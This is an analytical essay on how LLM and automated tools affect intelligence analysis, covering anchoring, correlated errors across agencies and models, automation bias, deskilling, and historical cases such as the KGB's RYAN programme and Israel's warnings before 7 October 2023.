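However, Soviet leaders could have feared an American attack even without the computer model. The board writes that it "is not clear" how far the model drove the Politburo's thinking, and it found no evidence of contingency plans based on the model. It guessed, plausibly, that a scientific-looking number would have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

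The order of events also suggests that the computer was not the main cause. According to Fischer, the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. In May, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer compares the estimate to a long-range forecast and the leadership's reaction to a hurricane alert. He also writes that Andropov was more alarmist about American intentions than other Politburo members. Andropov may have used the intelligence programme to investigate a fear he already had, and its instructions then directed officers to look for more evidence to support that fear.

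Colom Piella goes further and rejects the usual account of the most dangerous moment, NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, which rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. He argues from East German files that RYAN began in 1979 as a project to assess the use of computers in intelligence analysis and only started to become operational in 1984. If so, RYAN could not have led the Kremlin to mistake Able Archer for an attack. A Stasi note from August 1984, also in the Wilson Center's collection, supports his dating because it describes the KGB presenting a new system for detecting preparations for a first strike.

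Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for several things. The KGB could have been running its model of relative power in 1979, sending instructions to its stations in 1981, and still working out how to combine the signs in 1984. Soviet archives on the programme remain closed, and East German files mainly show what the KGB told an ally. Those files also contain hints of doubt inside the services. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, quotes a concern about a lack of "clear-headedness about the entire RYaN complex".

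RYAN therefore suggests that a large organisation can spend years collecting signs for one explanation without searching as systematically for signs against it. It is only weak evidence that a computer frightened a government into expecting war.

### What the first draft leaves out

When an intelligence service uses an LLM to draft key judgements, its analysts may also consider fewer hypotheses because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a supplied figure or answer and adjust it too little. An analyst who would have written "probably preparing to attack" might change the LLM's "probably an exercise" only to "probably an exercise, though an attack is possible".

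Beck's annotation experiment and Qazi's trial with physicians make this plausible. Neither tested people revising a drafted intelligence assessment, so any estimate of the size of the effect on analysts is an extrapolation.

Analysts can recover more easily from missing evidence than from a missing hypothesis. Suppose the hospital report turns up after the analyst has put the probability of an attack at 21.7 percent. Updating by Bayes' theorem raises it to 63.0 percent, the same figure she would have reached if she had seen the report earlier. Anchoring may keep her from raising her estimate that far, but she can still see that it should rise.

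Suppose the draft considers only an exercise and an attack. After all four items of evidence, the probability of an attack is 90 percent and that of an exercise is 10 percent. A new report then arrives that the neighbour has ordered its crews to leave their vehicles uncovered whenever a foreign satellite passes. The likelihood of this report is 0.05 under an exercise, 0.05 under an attack and 0.8 under a bluff. With all three hypotheses on the list, the report should raise the probability of a bluff from 4.6 to about 44 percent. But the draft leaves out the bluff, and the report is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so their probabilities don't change.

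An analyst using ACH might even remove the new report from her matrix, because it would seem not to help her choose between the hypotheses. If she kept the separate record of removed evidence that Heuer recommends, a reviewer who later considered a bluff could still find the report, but a machine's draft might not include such a record.

Faster work also gives analysts less opportunity to think of the missing explanation. *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson, the senior American naval intelligence analyst who wrote it, says these pressures seldom cause an immediate error. In the border example, drafts that consider only an exercise could be right every September for years, and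 during that time the agency would see that the work was faster but not that the drafts were leaving out other explanations.

People can narrow an assessment in the same way without software. The board found that in the 1984 American estimates, analysts included alternative scenarios but defended one strong interpretation by explaining away facts that did not fit. It wanted analysts to give each major explanation a rough probability and to assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. This would help with the filtered border estimate. Even a 21.7 percent chance of an attack could justify precautions, but a minister who reads only "probably an exercise" would not know the chance was that high.

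### How varied LLM answers are

Pfaff expects generative AI to push analysts towards the most common interpretations. Some evidence comes from creative writing. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that the answers formed two main groups, in which time was either a river or a weaver. They argued that models were converging on similar answers and that this threatened human creativity in the long term.

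Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 750 answers from 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The models compared time to a river in 80.5 percent of the answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and many rarer comparisons also appeared (an answer could contain more than one). In a set of 2,150 answers that the original researchers shared, the river's share was 90.2 percent and weaving's was 3.3 percent. The river dominated both sets, but "two groups" was the wrong description of the answers.

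The wider claim rested on a measure of text similarity, and a score above 0.8 was the main sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score often reflects a shared subject and style. The original same-prompt pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither team collected matching human answers, so these data cannot show whether people's answers would have been more varied.

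The way the models presented their answers may matter more for intelligence work. Of the 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the whole set appeared only in those lists. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1 percent. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. The less common ideas were often available, but a user who got only one metaphor was unlikely to see them.

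Unlike a metaphor, an explanation for troop movements can be right or wrong. If most of the evidence points to an exercise, a good model's answer should usually be an exercise, and more varied answers would not be an improvement. But a model that usually gives the most likely explanation can still be a poor source of alternatives. Suppose an LLM's answer is an exercise 80 percent of the time and a bluff 4 percent of the time. An analyst who asks 20 times has only a 56 percent chance of seeing the bluff at least once, even if the answers are independent. Asking for a list of explanations would be quicker and might well work better, though the metaphor experiments did not test this on intelligence questions.

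### When a tool supplies the missing hypothesis

The same software can also add hypotheses to an analyst's list. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to help analysts test their conclusions, according to The Cipher Brief. An LLM's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, which is encouraging for junior analysts. However, physicians can start from a list of known diseases, which is more reliable than any list of what a foreign government might be planning.

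Shea suggests widening the search with software that learns which words appear in similar contexts and proposes new search terms. An analyst who starts with brigades and exercises might then also get suggestions about ammunition or rail wagons. Shea recommends training such software on specialised reports. After training on material about weapons of mass destruction, for example, it would associate "mustard" with mustard gas instead of ketchup.

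That would make the results more relevant, but it could also work against his aim. In his example, the neglected hypothesis was that the country had bought the chemical for some other purpose. Software trained only on texts about weapons is less likely to suggest terms for a peaceful use. An analyst who wants to challenge a weapons hypothesis may need to search the general material that specialised training leaves out.

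Whether a tool widens or narrows the list of hypotheses depends largely on whether analysts add its ideas to their own or use them as a substitute. Suppose an analyst has a 60 percent chance of thinking of a bluff herself, and the tool has a 70 percent chance of listing it. If these chances are independent and she combines both lists, the chance that a bluff appears is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88 percent. If she uses only the tool's list, the chance is 70 percent.

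Even 70 percent would improve on her own 60, and a hurried analyst might do worse than 60 by herself. In 1983, long before LLMs, a review panel for the CIA's director complained of an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting" in American estimates that had failed. The panel had chosen failures to study, so its findings can't show how often analysts overlooked the right explanation. An agency could test a tool's effect with past cases that its analysts do not recognise. Some analysts would list hypotheses alone, some after seeing the tool's list and some before seeing it. The agency would then count how often each group's list included the explanation that proved correct.

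## How a shared tool makes separate judgements fail together

If one agency's draft leaves out the bluff, a second agency may notice during coordination. Its opinion is valuable mainly because it probably makes different mistakes. But if both agencies search with the same software or start from the same LLM's draft, they are more likely to be wrong on the same cases, which is called correlated error. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that either of them is right.

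### Three agencies and one tool

Suppose three agencies each answer yes or no to the same question, such as whether a neighbouring country will attack this autumn. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of cases. The majority is right in 78.4 percent of cases, which is the sum of the cases where all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3 percent) and those where exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1 percent).

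Now suppose all three agencies get a tool that is right 80 percent of the time. On each question, an agency adopts the tool's answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise relies on its own judgement, which is still right 70 percent of the time. The tool's errors are independent of the agencies' own, and the agencies can't tell when it is wrong. Each agency is then right in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 76 percent of cases.

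We can work out how often the agencies fail together by separating the cases the tool gets right from those it gets wrong. When the tool is right, an agency is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. When the tool is wrong, the agency has to ignore it and judge correctly, so the probability falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Within each column of the table, the agencies' errors are independent, so the same arithmetic applies as before.

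| | Tool right (80% of cases) | Tool wrong (20% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given agency is right | 88% | 28% | 76% |
| The majority is right | 96.0% | 19.1% | 80.6% |
| All three are wrong | 0.2% | 37.3% | 7.6% |

The last column weights the other two by 0.8 and 0.2. For example, all three agencies are wrong in 0.8 × 0.12³ + 0.2 × 0.72³ = 7.6 percent of cases.

The tool has made every agency more accurate and the majority slightly more accurate, but it has also made unanimous errors nearly three times as common. Dissent is now rarer when the majority is wrong, which is when it is most needed. Without the tool, the majority is wrong in 21.6 percent of cases, and one agency dissents in 87.5 percent of those (18.9 percent of all cases). With the tool, the majority is wrong in 19.4 percent of cases, and one agency dissents in 60.7 percent of those (11.8 percent of all cases).

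A minister who sees only the three answers will find them more reassuring than before, because the agencies agree more often. Without the tool, they agreed in 37 percent of cases and were right in 92.7 percent of those. With it, they agree in 62.6 percent of cases and are right in 87.8 percent of those. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. It suggests comparing the advisers' rate of disagreement with the rate expected if they were independent. Three independent agencies that were each right 76 percent of the time would disagree in about 55 percent of cases, but with the tool these three disagree in only 37 percent. A service could look for a similar shortfall in its own records, though it would need a reasonable estimate of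 each agency's accuracy, and easy questions also produce a lot of agreement.

The second opinion has become less useful. When the first agency was wrong, the second used to be right 70 percent of the time. With the tool, the second is right in only 52 percent of those cases, although it is now the more accurate agency overall.

A standard formula, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to LLMs, expresses this loss by converting correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If *N* votes have an average correlation of *ρ*, they count as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*) independent votes. The correlation between any two agencies' errors here is about 0.32, so the three agencies count as about 1.8 independent ones.

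Readers can make matters worse by treating overlapping evidence as independent and counting the shared part twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) discusses this mistake, called correlation neglect, in people who combine an AI's evidence with their own. In the border example, two agencies might each report that field hospitals have moved, both relying on the same classifier's label on the same image. If the minister's staff count the hospitals twice, their estimate of the probability of an attack rises from 86 to 97 percent, even though the second report adds no new evidence.

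### A second person at the same screen

The three-agency example assumes that agencies follow the tool at random. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person catches an automated aid's mistakes. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Forty-eight students did the simulated flight task alone and another 96 did it in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot was also responsible for watching the gauges and the map, while working through 75 multiplication problems.

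Crews of one or two people missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better than the people flying alone. If one person misses about 31 percent of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to very probably detect a difference of that size, though it could have missed a small benefit.

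The aid may not be the only reason the second person added so little. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Her own experiment had no pairs without an aid, so it can't separate the effect of sharing a task from the effect of relying on the aid. Either effect would be a problem for an agency that counts on a reviewer to catch what the analyst missed.

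In parallel, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied crews of trained pilots at NASA, apparently in the work they published in 2001. According to Skitka, these pilots, who flew in pairs, also over-relied on automation. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it shows that a second pilot doesn't eliminate the problem but may still reduce it.

Asking colleagues afterwards what they checked may not help much either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. An analyst could likewise sincerely tell a reviewer that she had seen other evidence for the classifier's label when there was none.

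Even when no machine is involved, a second opinion may not be fully independent of the first. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that they agree more often when the first reader is the more experienced. The researchers saw no harm to the service's results, so some dependence between readers may be tolerable.

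Switching the tool off doesn't necessarily make people's errors independent again. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In their first experiment, novices who had AI help during training became more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But help during training was associated with more shared errors than help during the diagnostic task itself. In the second experiment, novices who had AI help in an earlier part of the task made fewer shared errors after it was removed. So the effect of a shared tool on its users' errors seems to depend on when they use it. An agency that trains all its analysts on one system would have to test how this affects their errors.

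### Whether different models make different mistakes

An obvious remedy is to give each agency a different LLM. The most extensive test of whether this would help is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). For every pair of models on two public leaderboards, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Counting only these questions keeps pairs of good models from looking alike simply because both are usually right.

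| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. This is a problem for an intelligence service, which would want to buy the most accurate models available.

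Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead sets a baseline for each question from how often other models' wrong answers to it coincide. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured probably comes from tempting wrong options that would mislead many people too. This helps explain why models agree, but a user who consults two models still gets the same wrong answer from both.

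Researchers have since found shared errors on other kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The weaker models' votes probably explain part of that gap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors that different small models made on numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

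The most capable models also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had LLMs judge which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among several of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. A less accurate model may therefore give a better second opinion than another leading one, though it will also raise more false objections.

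A model from another family, meaning one built separately by a different developer, does not reliably make different errors. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a test of 17 models that answer questions about images, the average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, so changing families helped a little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditing model from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to improve on than one from the same family did. The audited system gained 10 points of accuracy over that model where their errors were least alike, and 3 points where they were most alike. That comparison covers only six set-ups, but it suggests that an agency should compare two models' errors on its own kind of question before relying on their disagreement.

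Running the same model several times is weaker still. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer what their teammates in cooperative tasks were trying to do. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11 percent and 9 percent. So when one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times out of five, compared with half the time for GPT-5.4-mini.

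Forecasting is closer to intelligence assessment, but the evidence there is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 questions that had since been settled. He reports an average error correlation of 0.77 and concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with noise. His measure can't support that conclusion, because he calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, two people who independently picked probabilities at random between 0 and 100 percent would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

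Spiro also tested whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. He found no significant shift once he allowed for their movement towards the truth. But he calculated that the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, so the result doesn't rule out that people absorb such errors.

### What would restore independence

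Different evidence is probably the best protection. If one agency relies on a classifier's labels and another on a source in the general staff, a mislabelled tent affects only the first. This works only if the second agency's evidence has a separate origin. A government that stages an exercise to hide an attack may deceive satellite analysts, sources and journalists alike.

People can also reach independent conclusions from the same evidence if they use different methods. In the Iraq estimate, the Energy Department's experts disagreed with the majority about the aluminium tubes because they knew what a centrifuge needs. Having a second LLM summarise the same reports changes the method much less than having an engineer examine the tubes.

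Alternatively, each agency could record its judgement before it sees the tool's answer. In the three-agency example, each agency would vote independently, with 70 percent accuracy, and the tool would have a fourth vote that also broke ties. The result would be wrong only if the tool and at least one agency were wrong, or if all three agencies were wrong. Its accuracy would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.027) + 0.2 × 0.343 = 84.7 percent, compared with 80.6 percent when the agencies blend the tool's answer into their own. All four would be wrong in only 0.2 × 0.027 = 0.5 percent of cases. However, a minister who reads only one agency's judgement would get one that is right 70 percent of the time instead of 76.

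*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared similar arrangements using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In one, a person received the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

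However, when the AI was wrong, separate judgement was about 12 points less accurate than giving a person the AI's advice. The second person, who had judged without the AI, sided against a wrong AI only 47 percent of the time. The same hard cases apparently misled both people and software. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which studies the same arrangement, notes that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information. Recording judgements first therefore keeps the tool from influencing them, but it can't remove errors that the analysts and the tool share.

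### When a shared tool is worth its correlated errors

Economists and computer scientists call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate, human evaluator. The firms can end up with worse employees overall when both use the algorithm, because both then overlook a good candidate whom it underrates. This can happen without a sudden failure of the algorithm, though Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that it does not always happen.

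Intelligence agencies have to choose which leads to follow. If two agencies rank intercepted calls with the same triage tool, both may leave the same revealing call unreviewed. If their rankings differed, one of them might reach it.

Others think the danger is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that, in a hiring game like this one, the best possible total result is at most twice what the firms achieve when each chooses for itself. This is reassuring about the average quality of employees, but less so about an intelligence failure such as a missed invasion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a single system could combine all the information that separate systems would have used, and so match or beat them. A tool that pooled three agencies' sources might well be better than anything one of them could build, but the agencies would have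 to keep collecting and judging separately, or there would soon be less to pool.

Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation also supports using good models despite their shared errors. Firms did best when they used recent models from several companies, although those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. They did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

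In the three-agency example, the benefit of a more accurate tool can outweigh the harm from correlated errors. If the tool is right more than about 93 percent of the time, all three agencies are wrong together less often than they were without it. At 95 percent accuracy, all three are wrong in 2.0 percent of cases and the majority is right in 92.2 percent. An agency would be making a mistake if it refused such a tool to keep its errors independent.

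At 80 percent accuracy, whether to use the tool depends on how much worse a unanimous error is than a contested one. Per 1,000 cases, the tool prevents about 71 errors in which one agency would have dissented, and adds about 49 in which no agency dissents. It therefore does more harm than good if a unanimous error is more than about one and a half times as bad as a contested one. A unanimous error could easily be that much worse when a single dissent would lead a minister to put forces on alert or ask for more collection. If ministers ignore dissent, the two kinds of error do about the same harm and the tool is worth having.

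Shared errors can help in some decisions. Beaumaster and Schrater compare two judgements that are each right 80 percent of the time. If the task fails only when both are wrong, it fails in 4 percent of cases with independent errors and 20 percent with fully shared ones. Warning is usually like this, since one agency that sees the attack coming may be enough. If the task fails when either judgement is wrong, as in a rescue that needs both the right building and the right night, it fails in 36 percent of cases with independent errors and 20 percent with fully shared ones.

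The tool also has to meet the 93 percent threshold in the cases that matter most. It might do so easily on ordinary autumn manoeuvres and still fail against a deliberate deception. When the tool is wrong, all three agencies are wrong together 37 percent of the time, however good its earlier record.

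## How dissent loses weight inside an organisation

In the example of three agencies that share a tool, one agency still dissents in about 61 percent of the cases where the majority is wrong. That dissent helps only if somebody acts on it, and reliance on automated tools could make such action less likely in four ways. A dissenter may have to disprove a number, and she may have less time to object. She may take the blame if she overrides the system and is wrong. After some years, she may no longer be able to judge the evidence without the software. Experiments bear on the last two, while the case for the first two rests mainly on reasoning and on examples from outside intelligence.

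### Arguing with a number

Suppose a forecasting tool puts the chance of an invasion at 12 percent and an analyst thinks it is much higher. If a colleague had given her that figure, she could ask which reports he relied on and challenge the weakest one. The tool may not show how it produced the figure, in which case she has to show that the figure is wrong without knowing what went into it.

When an analyst disagrees with an automated tool, her colleagues may be right to side with the tool. Suppose the tool is right about 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and she is right about 70 percent, with independent errors. The tool is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 percent. A supervisor who always backs the tool will therefore be right in about four disagreements out of five.

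Now suppose she has a report that the tool never processed, and that this report is eight times as likely if she is right as if the tool is right. The odds become 0.56 to 0.27, or about two to one in her favour. But to make this argument she has to know which reports the tool has processed, and her supervisor can't weigh it without knowing which findings came from a tool.

The British postmasters in the Post Office case were in a similar position. They had to explain away figures from software whose records they couldn't inspect, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless evidence showed otherwise. Intelligence supervisors don't have to follow such a rule, but a supervisor with a deadline might well make the same presumption.

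### Less time to object

A drafting tool makes an assessment faster to write, but not necessarily faster to find fault with. Suppose a reviewing office has 20 hours a week and receives five drafts, so it can spend four hours on each. If a tool helps analysts write 20 drafts a week, the reviewers have one hour for each. If finding contrary evidence takes two hours per draft, they can do it for at most ten drafts, and only by leaving the other ten unread.

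Speed can also help the dissenter, who can use the same software to look for contrary evidence. A draft that is ready on Monday instead of Thursday gives other agencies three more days to object. The effect on dissent therefore depends on whether the service uses the time it saves for review or for more drafts. Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on automation bias that time constraints can worsen or reduce the bias.

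### Who takes the blame

Kahn and colleagues note in their West Point paper that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Overriding a system looks like an action, while going along with it looks more like inaction.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, they judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. An analyst might reasonably expect her superiors to react as the participants did, although they are not a jury.

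Uneven blame can silence an analyst who thinks a tool is probably wrong. Suppose she expects five times as much blame for a mistaken override as for following a mistaken tool. To minimise her expected blame, she should override the tool only if she is more than 83 percent sure that it is wrong. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50 percent. If the question is whether an attack is coming, the country might want her to speak up even if she is only 20 percent sure that the tool is wrong.

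Sometimes an override does deserve blame. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that American F/A-18 pilots are told to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. But an intelligence service can't test judgements about a foreign general staff the way engineers can test thousands of nearly identical launches, so it has much weaker grounds for treating an override as a fault.

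Making people accountable for their accuracy might counteract this pressure. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

However, the result did not carry over to professional pilots. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, varied how accountable pilots were and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this finding came only from looking back through the data. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Wilkins remarks in a thesis on accountability and automation that there is surprisingly little research on the subject.

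Unlike the students, intelligence analysts also know what their audience thinks. In experiments during the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people thought in more complex ways when they had to justify their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know. When they knew the other person's views, they tended to shift their own towards them. An analyst who has to justify herself to a director with a strong opinion about the neighbour's army may therefore become more agreeable instead of more careful. Accountability would help most if analysts answered to people with no stake in the answer, or if their assessments were checked against later events.

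### Losing the skill to judge unaided

An analyst who can no longer work from the raw material has little basis for disagreeing with a machine's account of it. The most prominent evidence that people lose skills this way comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

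The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, and other things changed too. In the second period the doctors also did 734 examinations with the software, which raised their total from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Such software usually raises detection in randomised trials, so explanations such as workload or a different mix of patients are hard to dismiss.

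Spotting a growth on a screen is also unlike most of an analyst's work. An analyst needs to know a language, remember how an army behaved six years ago, and notice that a source has changed his tone. These skills might last longer than a doctor's visual habits. They might instead decay unnoticed, because an intelligence service has no measure comparable to a hospital's count of adenomas. The medical novices in *Tool and Trainer?* showed that working with AI doesn't always reduce skill.

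An intelligence service can also lose skill by replacing linguists with engineers, even if no individual forgets anything. Former Israeli officers say Israel's largest intelligence unit did this before the attack of 7 October 2023.

### The warnings Israel received in 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, which governed Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had an office whose job was to argue against Aman's assessments.

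Before Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence (Aman) believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis call this belief the *conceptzia*, or concept. After the war, a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat recommended an office for devil's advocacy. The office is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

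By 2023 the Israeli military's devil's advocate office had shrunk to one civilian employee and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. Its head still gave four warnings in the weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

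Other warnings came from Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In July, one of its non-commissioned officers reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. The Media Line's *IDF Ignored Warning of Hamas Attack Weeks Before October 7* describes a 19 September document, also based on the unit's intelligence, that came close to predicting the number of hostages. Ynetnews' *October 7* lists the signs that reached intelligence staff on the night before the attack.

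| When in 2023 | Source of the warning | Content | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | NCO in Unit 8200 | Hamas was rehearsing for a war | A senior officer called the scenario "completely imaginary" |
| Early September | Mid-ranking analysts | Attempts to breach the fence meant that Hamas was willing to escalate | The top intelligence officer in Southern Command disagreed |
| 19 September | Document based on Unit 8200 intelligence | Hamas aimed to take 200 to 250 hostages | Ignored |
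| 21 and 26 September | Head of the devil's-advocate office, in writing | Hamas would soon start a confrontation | Notes went to senior decision-makers, who kept their view |
| 26 and 27 September | The same officer, in person | The same | The same |
| Night of 6–7 October | Intelligence reports from Gaza | Five kinds of unusual activity | Officials found a separate explanation for each |

Unlike most dissenters, the devil's advocate could get his notes to military and political leaders, and he argued his case in person at a meeting with the head of military intelligence. But he argued from the political situation, and his superiors knew that disagreeing was his job, which may have made him easier to discount. His warning was also less specific than Unit 8200's. The headline of an Israeli report quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which are much smaller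 than an invasion.

The NCO, by contrast, had detailed evidence and believed what she wrote, but her warnings did not get far up the chain of command. Nobody knows what would have happened if Aman's leaders had heard her evidence and the devil's advocate's argument together.

### Was a fixed belief enough?

Hanauer and Connell blame the failure mainly on Israeli leaders who would not give up a new *conceptzia*, the belief that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and would not risk the money Gazans earned in Israel. Israel obtained a detailed Hamas invasion plan, code-named Jericho Wall, but Aman officials dismissed it as aspirational. When border lookouts reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on model villages, analysts and superiors decided the exercises were for show.

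Such a belief had been enough in 1973, when AI could have played no part, and that is the best reason to think it was enough this time. Shortly before the war that year, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov of Southern Command reported that Egypt's exercise by the Suez Canal might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass the reports on.

The last night before the attack shows how people with a fixed belief can dismiss several warnings by considering each one separately. Hamas members activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, rocket units and anti-tank units moved, senior Hamas figures behaved suspiciously, and there was movement near a bunker of the military chief, Mohammed Deif. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer began the night thinking an attack had a 1 percent chance, and that each of these five signs was three times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. Any one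 sign would raise his estimate only to about 3 percent, but all five, if independent, would raise it to 71 percent. Even if the *conceptzia* had made him start at 0.1 percent, they would raise it to 20 percent, which ought to be enough to put a division on alert.

In fairness to the officers, the signs were probably not independent. A single order for an exercise could have produced several of them at once, and Hamas had activated SIM cards in earlier exercises. Officers considered a third explanation, that Hamas was preparing for an Israeli attack, according to a military investigation quoted in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026). Commanders go underground both when they expect to be bombed and when they are about to attack. The signs were good evidence that something unusual was happening but weaker evidence of what it was.

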